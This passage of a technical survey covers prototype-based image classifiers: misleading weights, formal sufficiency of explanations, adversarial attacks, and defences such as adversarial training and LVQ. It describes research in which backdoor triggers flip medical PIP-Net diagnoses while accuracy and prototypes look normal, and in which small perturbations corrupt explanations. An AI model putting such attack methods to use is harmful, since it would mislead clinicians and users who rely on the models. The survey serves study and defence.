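- A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a bird of a different colour, because both had a dotted pattern.

Several prototypes of the white pelican looked nearly the same but depended on different properties. Someone who saw only the pictures could not tell them apart.

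The evidence for the scores themselves is weaker. Nobody knows the correct scores for a given prototype, so Nauta and colleagues checked some surprising cases by looking at the test images that matched best. They also report that scores computed from training and test images didn't differ significantly, but their p-values are close to zero, which would normally indicate a significant difference. The changes can overlap, because smoothing out texture may also blur shapes. Nauta and colleagues didn't test whether the extra information helps people predict what a model will do.

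### When a weaker match outvotes a stronger one

Saralajew and colleagues objected in 2024 that if nothing limits the weights in the classification head, a less similar prototype can count for more than the most similar one. The user then sees a close match at the top of the list, although a prototype further down had more influence on the decision.

Their main example is PIP-Net, whose similarities lie between 0 and 1 but whose weights have no upper limit. On CUB-200, its weights averaged 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. At those averages, a blue jay prototype with a similarity of 0.6 would add about 8.5 to its class score, while a green jay prototype with a similarity of 0.9 would add about 7.8.

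Saralajew and colleagues show this happening with a photograph of a fish crow, which PIP-Net classified as a common raven. The most similar prototype showed feathers and correctly indicated the crow, but a less similar prototype, showing a hooked beak, had a larger weight and made PIP-Net choose the raven. In another case, the scarlet tanager and the summer tanager shared a prototype for the colour pattern of the head, and its larger weight for the scarlet tanager led to a wrong answer. Saralajew and colleagues argue that the two species would probably have tied if the weights of each class had to add up to 1.

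Even with equal weights, the total evidence can favour a different class from the closest match, as in the earlier example with species A and B. This is not a defect in itself, and users can check the sum if the display lists the weights. The objection is stronger when weights differ greatly between classes for no reason a user could recognise. It applies less to ProtoPNet, where the weight between a prototype and its own class is usually close to 1.

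Limiting the weights can reduce accuracy. When Saralajew and colleagues made the weights of each class in PIP-Net add up to 1, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 28.6% on CUB-200 and from 88.2% to 25.3% on photographs of cars. With the same limit, their Classification-by-Components head still reached 87.8% and 93.0%, because it can also use absent prototypes as evidence. Its explanations therefore include what the image lacks. For example, it distinguished a vermilion flycatcher from a cardinal partly by the absence of the cardinal's broad beak.

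### One explanation, two penguins

A short list of prototypes may also leave out something essential. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a five-prototype model that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The table gives the weights and the similarities for two images.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first image | Similarity, second image |
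|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first image, the emperor scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal scores 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the model outputs "royal penguin". If the display shows only the most activated prototype, the explanation is that the image contains a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8. The user can also infer that every other similarity is at most 8. The second image gets the same explanation and allows the same inference, but the emperor scores 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 against the royal's 115, so the model outputs "emperor penguin".

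Soria and colleagues therefore ask for an explanation that guarantees the class. In formal logic, an abductive explanation is a condition that the input meets and that is sufficient for the result. They apply this idea to the features of an image and call the result an abductive latent explanation, "latent space" being another name for feature space. Let f be the backbone, v the image to explain and c its predicted class. A condition φ on the features is a correct explanation if

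for every image x: φ(f(x), f(v)) implies that the model assigns x to class c.

The simplest way to build a list of prototypes that guarantees the decision is to add prototypes in order of similarity, starting with the highest, until no other class can win. At each step, the listed similarities are known exactly, and the others must lie between 0 and the lowest listed one. To test whether another class can win, the check uses the values in that range that are worst for the predicted class.

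In the penguin example, the royal's beak alone doesn't guarantee the decision, because the similarities to both emperor prototypes could be as high as 8. The next prototype, the emperor's neck patch, has a similarity of 3, so none of the remaining similarities can exceed 3. In the worst case, the emperor's beak and the black back both reach 3 while the yellow crests drop to 0. The emperor then scores 30 + 30 + 21 = 81, and the royal scores 15 + 80 + 0 = 95. The royal still wins, so these two prototypes guarantee the decision. Although the neck patch counts as evidence for the emperor, it belongs in the explanation because its low similarity rules out strong matches further down the list.

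### How known distances limit the others

Another approach uses the positions of the prototypes in feature space. If a patch lies close to one prototype, it can't also be close to a second prototype that is far from the first. The triangle inequality makes this precise. For a patch z and prototypes p and q,

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q).

The distances between prototypes are fixed after training, so a patch's distance to one prototype limits its possible distances to all the others. For example, if a patch is at distance 1 from prototype p, and prototype q is at distance 5 from p, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from q. With ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to q is at most log(17/16), or about 0.06.

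Two measured distances can narrow this down further, because the patch must lie where two spheres meet. Suppose two prototypes are 6 apart and the patch is 5 from each. By Pythagoras, the patch is 4 from the midpoint between the prototypes, so it lies on a sphere of radius 4 around that midpoint. If a third prototype is 10 from the midpoint, at right angles to the line joining the first two, the patch must be between 6 and 14 from it. The triangle inequality applied to either measured distance alone gives a wider range of about 5.4 to 15.4. Soria and colleagues prove that a sphere constructed this way is the smallest one containing all the points where the two original spheres meet.

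An explanation of this kind lists pairs of a patch and a prototype, with the distance between them. The algorithm adds pairs until it can guarantee the class, then removes every pair it can do without. The final list is minimal, meaning that dropping any pair would lose the guarantee the bounds provide, but a different, shorter list may exist. The procedure uses only simple geometry, whereas similar pixel-based explanations require computationally intensive general-purpose solvers.

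### Ten prototypes are rarely enough

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average explanation size separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. The MNIST sample contained no misclassified images.

| Dataset | Prototypes needed, correct | Prototypes needed, incorrect | Pairs needed, correct | Pairs needed, incorrect |
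|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 868 | 941 | 277 | 394 |
| Oxford Flowers | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
| Oxford Pets | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| CUB-200 | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

The prototype columns come from adding prototypes in order of similarity, and the pair columns come from the triangle inequality. MNIST was the only dataset where ten prototypes were enough, on average, to explain a decision. On CUB-200, explaining an incorrect decision took, on average, all 98,000 pairs of a prototype and a patch (2,000 prototypes times 49 patches). Wrong decisions had longer explanations on every dataset where the comparison was possible, so Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could be a warning sign that a model is unsure.

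They conclude that nearly all of the usual ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading. Averages alone can't establish this, because a few very long explanations can raise an average considerably. On Stanford Cars, where correct decisions needed 12.3 prototypes on average, ten may have been enough for many images. The method can also overstate how many prototypes a guarantee requires, because it limits each similarity separately, and its worst case may combine values that no image could produce together. Still, the averages on CUB-200 and CIFAR-100 are in the hundreds, so ten prototypes must often be too few for this method to guarantee the class.

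A difference in tests explains the apparent conflict with Davoodi and colleagues, who found that ProtoPNet made most of its decisions in the same way when they kept only the ten most activated prototypes. They deleted the other prototypes, so these contributed nothing, whereas Soria and colleagues allow the others to take any value consistent with the explanation. The penguin example passes the first test because the royal wins by 80 to 0 with only its beak left, but it fails the second because an emperor penguin can fit the same explanation. The top ten may therefore account for most of an image's score without showing the user which other images would get the same answer.

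### Shorter explanations with other similarities

The geometry above assumes ordinary straight-line distance, which many newer models don't use. In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to several other kinds of similarity:

- For cosine similarity, they use the angle between two vectors, which obeys the triangle inequality. The more common "cosine distance", 1 minus the cosine, doesn't. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two short steps add up to 0.59, but the direct distance is 1.
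- In PIP-Net, the similarities of a patch to all prototypes add up to 1. If the listed prototypes account for 0.9, no other prototype can have a similarity above 0.1 at that patch.
- If each prototype is a probability distribution with the same spread in every direction, they convert its score back into an ordinary distance and use the same spheres as before.
- For ProtoPool, which subtracts the average similarity from the highest, they limit the two quantities separately and combine the extremes.

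The next table gives the average number of prototypes needed to guarantee a decision. For PIP-Net, it uses the shorter of two listing methods. The TesNet figure for Oxford Pets is calculated from the reported share, 4.4% of the prototypes.

| Model | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with probability distributions | 257 | 63 | 95 |
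| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 |
| PIP-Net | 103 | 30 | 18 |

Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its head, which has no negative weights and connects each class to only a few prototypes. They can list just the prototypes with a weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score, and then check whether any other class could exceed it. However, Saralajew and colleagues criticised PIP-Net's unlimited weights. A head can make it easy to prove that an explanation is sufficient and still give a weak match the most influence.

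Short explanations didn't require lower accuracy. TesNet was the most accurate of these models on CUB-200, at 86.8%, and needed less than a fifth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet. The number of prototypes needed also varied widely between images. PIP-Net averaged 18 on CUB-200 with a standard deviation of 38, so many images must have needed far fewer and some far more. The more precise geometric methods were often too slow, and for TesNet they exceeded the time limit on CUB-200.

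### Partial interpretability

Defenders can reply that the objection about sufficiency applies only to the shortened display. The full set of similarities and weights always determines the class, and anyone can check the sum, which isn't possible with an approximate explanation from outside the model. But few people would read 2,000 similarities. Soria and colleagues accept that explanations with thousands of entries are too long to be useful, but they regard this as a finding about current prototype networks rather than a fault of their method. Removing redundant prototypes after training would shorten the lists.

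Others treat poor resemblance as a problem that better training and better displays can solve. One remedy is to show several matching patches for each prototype so that the user can see what they have in common. *DisParQ* (2026) tested a newer method for learning part prototypes with 120 participants, who rated how consistently the patches of a prototype showed the same part. They rated the newer method significantly higher than PIP-Net. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users repair a model. In its study, 54 participants took prototypes that seemed to mix different things, sorted their patches into separate concepts, and judged the resulting prototypes. These studies address whether a prototype has a clear meaning, but a clear prototype can still have a misleading weight or be only a small part of the reason for a decision.

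Saralajew and colleagues make the more modest claim that a deep prototype network is at best partially interpretable. With a well-designed head, the user can follow the final step from similarities to class, but the backbone remains a black box, so nobody can fully explain why two patches are close in feature space. They make the stronger claim only for models that compare pixels directly, where the prototypes are themselves images and a person can understand the distance.

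They apply the same standard to their own deep model. When the model compared a fish crow with the raven class, they couldn't interpret the prototype that contributed most to the raven's score. In another case, the model counted the absence of water in the background as evidence for a cardinal, since cardinals in CUB-200 often appear away from the coast. The prototypes made that reasoning visible, though a user might reject it.

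Prototypes can reveal shortcuts that a model has learned, which may be the best practical argument for partial interpretability. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for skin lesions that had learned prototypes of coloured patches found only in photographs of benign lesions. A developer who sees such a prototype can recognise the shortcut without understanding the rest of the backbone. The interactive method ProtoPDebug lets users mark such prototypes, then penalises the model for learning them again. However, accuracy can fall if users reject useful features that look wrong to them.

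## How easily can an attacker fool a deep prototype network?

Researchers have shown that an attacker can make a prototype network output the wrong class, make its explanation nonsensical without changing the class, or tamper with its stored prototypes. A small change to an image is enough for the first two. Tampering with prototypes requires access to the model or its training, which an attacker has if, for example, they train the model and pass it on to others.

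### Changing the predicted class

Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, attacked ProtoPNets on CUB-200 and Stanford Cars with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255 or 8/255. For comparison, they also attacked an attentional pooling network, which learns which image regions to focus on but has no prototypes. The table gives accuracy on Stanford Cars under ten-step PGD.

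| Backbone | Model | Unaltered images | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ProtoPNet | 84.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | Attentional pooling | 91.2% | 28.8% | 6.9% |
| VGG-19 | ProtoPNet | 85.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| VGG-19 | Attentional pooling | 91.5% | 23.8% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-34 | ProtoPNet | 88.3% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-34 | Attentional pooling | 90.5% | 16.3% | 6.6% |

A change of 2/255 moves each colour value by at most two levels on the 8-bit scale, and ten steps of PGD is a weak attack by current standards. But ProtoPNet lost nearly all its accuracy, and it did worse than the network without prototypes on every backbone. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (*This Looks Like That... Does it?*, 2021) trained two ProtoPNets that correctly classified 75.8% and 79.6% of test images from the CUB-200 bird dataset. Both scored 0.0% under PGD at 8/255.

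An attacker who can't see inside the network has a harder task. Nakka and Salzmann used other networks to create altered images and gave them to ProtoPNet. Images made with an ordinary VGG-16 reduced the VGG-16 ProtoPNet's accuracy on cars from 84.5% to 27.8%. Images made with DenseNet-121, a different type of network, reduced it only to 75.5%. Knowing which backbone a model uses therefore helps an attacker considerably.

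To see why the attacks worked, Nakka and Salzmann examined four photographs of a black-footed albatross that ProtoPNet misclassified under attack. In one, the bird's beak matched the beak of a similar species. In another, its wing matched a prototype of a beak. In the other two, the strongest match was with a background prototype, such as water. They concluded that patches from different classes lie too close together in feature space and that background prototypes are easy targets for an attacker, though four photographs are too few to establish this explanation.

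### Changing the explanation but not the class

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked a 15-prototype version of Li and colleagues' autoencoder model on MNIST. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 (an ℓ∞ bound). Their version of PGD moved the encoded digit away from the prototypes of its own class and towards the others, with a penalty for changing the predicted class.

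In one example, an image of a 2 started at a distance of 0.23 from the closest prototype, which also showed a 2. After the attack, its distance from that prototype was 1.29, and the closest prototype, at 0.94, showed a 0. The model still output 2, so the explanation shown to a user would have been that the image is a 2 because it looks like a 0. The attack had the same effect across the test set. Before it, nearly all digits were closer, on average, to the prototypes of their own class than to those of any other class. Afterwards, the distances to the correct class and to the closest wrong class had almost the same distribution.

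The attack works because this model's class scores depend on the distances to all the prototypes, so the predicted class can stay the same even when a different prototype becomes the closest. In a nearest prototype classifier, making a prototype of the wrong class the closest would also change the output.

Hoffmann and colleagues attacked ProtoPNet in a similar way. They started with a prototype of a bird's head that correctly matched the head in a test image. They then changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 so that the prototype matched the bird's stomach instead, often with very high similarity. The model still predicted the correct class.

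They tested this attack on 200 correctly classified test images. For each image, they tried to move the matches of the five most similar prototypes to another part of the image, and counted a success if at least one moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the images with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. A stricter measure, such as requiring all five to move, could have given lower rates, but one absurd match near the top of the list may be enough to mislead a user.

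The second test in the same paper involved no attacker. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, and people barely notice the traces it leaves. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen bird species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. This could happen by accident when a dataset combines several sources. Networks trained on these images classified 80% to 82% of test images correctly when the same species were compressed in the test set, but only 45% to 50% when no test images were compressed.

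The networks had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species. In the example images, removing the compression greatly reduced the similarity to the top prototype and changed which prototypes ranked highest. The displayed prototypes did not show that compression mattered. An attacker who can supply some of the training images could plant such a clue. Compressing a random half of all images during training largely solved the problem. Accuracy was then 75% to 77% on the partly compressed test set and 76% to 78% on the original one.

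In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, PIP-Net's matches were the most stable in both location and strength under small, non-adversarial image changes. Pruning appeared to remove ProtoPNet's more sensitive prototypes on birds and cars, but it did not make ProtoPNet's class predictions more robust.

### Pixels outside the highlighted region

Every layer of a prototype network's backbone combines information from neighbouring positions, so the features of one patch can depend on a large part of the image. When the network draws a box around a matching region, the match can therefore depend on pixels outside the box, though users naturally assume that it depends only on those inside.

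Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this by altering only the pixels outside the box. They used PGD to weaken the match with the most similar prototype. If the match depended only on what was inside the box, the attack would have no effect. They allowed a total change of 0.4, in 40 steps of at most 0.01, so the results aren't directly comparable with those at 8/255.

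The table gives the averages for CUB-200 with a ResNet-34 backbone. The shift in location is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It is 0% if the box stays in place and 100% if the two boxes don't overlap.

| Model | Shift in location | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
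| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |

The attack targeted a single prototype, yet accuracy fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. TesNet lost the least similarity. Sacha and colleagues got similar results when they retrained it without its special loss terms. They therefore attribute its stability mainly to its similarity function, which doesn't use ProtoPNet's formula for converting distances into similarities.

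They also proposed a remedy in which the network processes each image twice during training, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked. An extra loss term penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. Randomly covering parts of the training images helps further. For ProtoPNet, the two measures together reduced the fall in similarity from 23.7% to 1.7% and raised accuracy after the attack to 74.0%, with no loss on unaltered images. ProtoPool improved much less, with the fall in similarity going from 11.2% to 8.4%. The second pass makes training take about 40% longer.

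A related measure, the stability score in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), is the share of images in which a prototype still matches the same object part after the image is perturbed. It can detect a match that shifts from head to stomach, but not a shift within the same part.

### Replacing birds with cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, considered an attacker with full access to the model and its data. They trained ProtoViTs on CUB-200, then replaced each prototype with the closest patch in feature space from a set of unrelated photographs. The set was either Stanford Cars or 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species that CUB-200 doesn't include. Some further training compensated for the remaining differences. The table gives accuracy in recognising CUB-200 birds, averaged over five runs.

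| Backbone | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

One manipulated model matched a least auklet's eye to a car headlight with a similarity score of 3.23 out of a maximum of 4, and this match contributed most to its correct answer. Other matches seemed to be based on colour, such as blue feathers with blue bodywork.

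A user who saw car parts in a bird classifier would know at once that something was wrong. Patches from other birds would be much harder to detect, especially since the display shows only small cut-outs. The experiment also casts doubt on explanations from models that nobody has manipulated. Replacing bird parts with car parts lowered CaiT-XXS-24's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so the model's accuracy is poor evidence that its prototypes show anything relevant to birds.

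Baniecki and Biecek's result shows that a model can remain accurate with prototypes that make no sense to a person. The original prototypes may still have been meaningful, because the further training could have adapted the model to the new ones. The result also doesn't show that any image would work as a prototype. When Baniecki and Biecek used car images in the normal projection step, accuracy fell to between 68.6% and 77.1%.

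### Hidden triggers in medical models

PIP-Net has no projection step, so this kind of replacement doesn't apply to it. Baniecki and Biecek instead gave it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that changes the prediction whenever an image contains a particular mark, called a trigger. They used some PIP-Nets that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and others that classified bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The triggers were four small patterns, which could each appear in any corner of the image.

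The disguised version of the attack changes the prediction but keeps the explanation close to the original. The "red herring" version can also change the explanation, which may then show convincing evidence for the wrong answer. The table gives results for the ConvNeXt-tiny backbone.

| Images | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions changed by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
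| Skin lesions | disguised | 87.6% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Skin lesions | red herring | 87.6% | 87.6% | 97.3% |
| Bone X-rays | disguised | 82.6% | 80.2% | 83.6% |
| Bone X-rays | red herring | 82.6% | 82.2% | 95.8% |

Accuracy on normal images hardly changed in most of these cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. ResNet backbones were harder to attack. The trigger changed 75% to 91% of their predictions, and their accuracy on normal images fell by up to 6.4 percentage points.

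Looking through the prototypes doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the images that illustrate them contain no triggers. With some patterns or corners, however, the explanation highlighted the trigger itself. PIP-Net can abstain from classifying unfamiliar images, but this offered little protection in these experiments. The medical models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

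Baniecki and Biecek suggest considering concept bottleneck models for secure applications. These models first predict concepts that people have named and labelled, such as "yellow beak", then predict the class from those concepts. A developer can compare each named concept with the image, and the models have no projection step for an attacker to manipulate. But their paper doesn't test backdoors on concept bottleneck models, so the advantage is still a conjecture.

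Its other suggestion, user feedback through ProtoPDebug, is also untested against these attacks. Elhadri and colleagues point out that malicious human feedback can itself corrupt a model. They list adversarial attacks among the open safety problems of part-prototype networks, and none of the 53 papers they surveyed offered solutions to these problems.

### Why the head inherits the backbone's weakness

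The head of a deep prototype network receives only features. If an attacker can give a photograph of a sparrow the features of a warbler, no rule for comparing features with prototypes can recover the correct answer.

For example, suppose the features of an image lie on the line between two prototypes, at distance 1 from A and 3 from B. A nearest prototype classifier outputs A until the features have moved a distance of 1 towards B. If the backbone magnifies a small change in that direction 100 times, an ℓ2 change of 0.01 in the pixels is enough to move them that far. If it never magnifies changes, the attacker needs an ℓ2 change of at least 1.

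Moving the prototypes further apart doesn't by itself make the network harder to fool. Multiplying all features and prototypes by ten makes every distance ten times larger, but the classifier makes the same decisions, so the same altered images fool it. The distances between prototypes therefore indicate robustness only relative to how strongly the backbone magnifies changes in the pixels. Models that compare pixels directly avoid this problem because the attacker's change and the distances to the prototypes are both measured in pixel space.

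Zheng and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis. The theory of self-explaining models requires the weights on the evidence to change little when the evidence changes little. Li and colleagues' model meets this requirement because its weights are constant. The attack still worked because the requirement does not limit how much the evidence can change when the pixels change. Zheng and colleagues proposed either training the encoder on altered images or limiting how strongly it responds to changes in its input. Khan and colleagues took the second approach in 2026 with Lipschitz training.

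A robust backbone is necessary, but the rest of the design can also affect robustness. ProtoPNet was less robust than attentional pooling with the same backbones, and TesNet's matches were more stable than ProtoPNet's. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the head, because each design also trains its backbone differently.

### Adversarial training and other defences

Adversarial training, the most common empirical defence, generates altered images throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Hoffmann and colleagues tried a fast version that makes each altered image with a single gradient step from a random starting point, with a perturbation size of 8/255. The last column of the table gives the share of images on which they could move a prototype's match.

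| Backbone | Training | Unaltered images | Under PGD, 8/255 | Explanation attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the networks still misclassified at least three quarters of the images under attack. It protected the explanations better than the predicted class, although it was designed to protect the class. Nakka and Salzmann obtained similar results with the same method. Their adversarially trained ProtoPNets correctly classified 55% to 60% of unaltered CUB-200 images, and 10% to 18% under PGD at 8/255.

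They also proposed a defence that needs no altered images during training. It pushes the important regions of an image away from the prototypes of other classes and uses an attention module to reduce the influence of the background. On Stanford Cars with a VGG-16 backbone, the defence raised ProtoPNet's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 32.9%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.8%.

However, Nakka and Salzmann reduced the defended model's accuracy to 23.4%, lower than the direct attack did, by using altered images made with a separate VGG-16. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could use those images too, so its true robust accuracy is at most 23.4%. The direct attack must have missed many adversarial examples, which suggests that the defence works partly by making gradients less useful to the attacker.

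More thorough testing would probably have lowered the figure further. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of privacy attacks, takes three requirements from the checklist of Carlini and colleagues: attacks should be adaptive (designed for the particular defence), they should be diverse, and researchers should verify that they have converged. Nakka and Salzmann adapted their attack by targeting both parts of their model together, but none of their attacks took more than ten steps. Hoffmann and colleagues used a 40-step attack designed for explanations, but only ten-step PGD to test the class prediction. Sacha and colleagues evaluated their remedy with the same benchmark attack that had exposed the problem. None of the three used AutoAttack.

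The most thoroughly tested defence is Adv-DPNP, which Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*. It has one prototype per class, all at the same distance from the origin of feature space. The class score is the dot product of the features with the prototype, so the closest prototype has the highest score. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, these don't correspond to pictures a user could inspect.

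Training pulls features towards the prototype of their class, pushes neighbouring prototypes apart, and penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its altered version. Both versions of each image update the backbone, but the altered one doesn't directly move the prototypes, to keep them representative of normal images. The next table compares Adv-DPNP with other training methods on a ResNet-18, using AutoAttack at 8/255.

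| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.2% | 57.9% | 25.0% |
| TRADES, which also penalises changed predictions | 81.4% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 25.1% |
| AT-HE, which compares only directions | 80.3% | 47.3% | 57.1% | 25.7% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.6% | 49.2% | 59.8% | 25.4% |

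Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also checked whether their model seemed robust only because its gradients were hidden. Increasing PGD from 20 to 500 steps lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy just slightly, from 53.3% to 52.5%. An adaptive attack that used the model's own training loss left accuracy at 53.4%, almost the same as with the standard loss. AutoAttack lowered accuracy further, to 49.2%, so that is the figure to rely on.

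Adv-DPNP is only slightly more robust than earlier methods. Under AutoAttack, it correctly classifies 18 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images than TRADES, and on CIFAR-100 AT-HE does slightly better than Adv-DPNP. The gain in clean accuracy is clearer, at 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points over the next best adversarially trained model.

By contrast, the prototypes were much better separated. On CIFAR-10, the smallest angle between any two of them was 94.5 degrees, compared with 64.9 degrees between the class weights under ordinary adversarial training. With ten classes, this angle can't exceed 96.4 degrees. Yet under AutoAttack, accuracy rose by only one percentage point, and the model still misclassified half of the images.

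## Why can distances to prototypes be turned into a guarantee?

When an attacker changes an image, its distance to each prototype can grow or shrink by at most the size of the change. If every prototype of another class is sufficiently farther from the image than the closest prototype is, no change of a given size can make one of them the closest. A nearest prototype classifier already computes these distances to make its decision, so it can provide a certificate with almost no extra computation. The size of the certificates depends on where training places the prototypes.

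### Learning vector quantization and GLVQ

Learning vector quantization (LVQ) goes through the training images one at a time and moves nearby prototypes. A prototype w with the same label as the image x moves towards it, and one with a different label moves away:

w ← w + α(x − w) if the labels agree,
w ← w − α(x − w) if they differ.

The step size α is small and usually shrinks during training. The LVQ1 version moves only the closest prototype. LVQ2.1 moves the two closest, but only if exactly one of them has the right label and the image lies near the midplane between them. This concentrates training on images close to the decision boundary.

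With LVQ2.1, the prototypes eventually drift apart and accuracy falls. *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (Sato and Yamada, 1995) explains why. Each prototype moves by α times its distance from the image. If the classifier gets the image right, the prototype with the wrong label is further away, so it is pushed away more than the one with the right label is pulled closer. Over many images, repulsion therefore outweighs attraction.

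Their own method, GLVQ, replaces the hand-written rule with a loss function that gradient descent can minimise. For a training image, let d⁺ be the distance to the closest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the closest prototype of any other class. The loss is based on

μ = (d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻).

This ratio lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier gets the image right. It reaches −1 when the image coincides with a prototype of its own class. Training minimises the sum of f(μ) over all training images, where f is an increasing function. If d⁺ and d⁻ are squared straight-line distances, gradient descent moves the two prototypes as follows, with a constant factor absorbed into α:

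w⁺ ← w⁺ + α f′(μ) × d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻)² × (x − w⁺)
w⁻ ← w⁻ − α f′(μ) × d⁺/(d⁺ + d⁻)² × (x − w⁻)

An example shows how GLVQ differs from LVQ2.1. Class A has a prototype at (0, 0), class B has one at (4, 0), and a training image of class A lies at (1, 3). Its distances from the two prototypes are √10, or about 3.162, and √18, or about 4.243. With squared distances, μ = (10 − 18)/(10 + 18), or about −0.29. GLVQ moves the A prototype towards the image 1.34 times as far as it moves the B prototype away. LVQ2.1 would move the A prototype only 0.75 times as far as the B prototype. GLVQ prototypes settle near the data of their class because each correctly classified image pulls its own class's prototype closer by more than it pushes the other away.

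Sato and Yamada chose an f whose slope is greatest at μ = 0 and becomes more sharply peaked there as training proceeds, so images near the boundary gradually come to dominate training. They tested GLVQ on 500 classes of printed Chinese characters, with one prototype per class. It recognised 99.95% of the test characters, compared with 99.89% for LVQ2.1 and 99.77% for a method that used the average of each class as its prototype.

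A single point represents a handwritten digit poorly, because people write the same digit with different slants and stroke widths. Generalized tangent LVQ (GTLVQ) replaces each point with a flat surface, made up of a point t plus any combination of a few learned directions. If the columns of a matrix B hold these directions, at right angles to each other and with length 1, the distance from an image to the surface is

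d(x) = ‖x − t − BBᵀ(x − t)‖₂.

This is the straight-line distance to the closest point on the surface. In the example, if class A had the whole vertical line through (0, 0) as its prototype, the image at (1, 3) would be 1 away from it instead of 3.162. A GTLVQ model is therefore a nearest prototype classifier with infinitely many prototypes.

### Resistance without adversarial training

People often described LVQ as robust before anyone had tested it thoroughly against attacks. In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) trained several LVQ models on MNIST without adversarial examples. They ran nine attacks, some using gradients and others only the model's outputs, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. For comparison, they also attacked an ordinary convolutional network and the adversarially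 trained network of Madry and colleagues.

The table gives the accuracy that remained. The ℓ0 limit is the number of pixels an attacker may change, by any amount. GMLVQ is a variant that learns its own distance measure.

| Model | Prototypes per class | Unaltered images | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 99% | 50% | 0% | 73% |
| Adversarially trained network | – | 99% | 52% | 93% | 1% |
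| GLVQ | 1 | 83% | 49% | 2% | 64% |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95% | 68% | 5% | 79% |
| GTLVQ | 1 | 95% | 68% | 3% | 80% |
| GTLVQ | 10 | 97% | 77% | 4% | 85% |
| GMLVQ | 49 | 93% | 3% | 0% | 18% |

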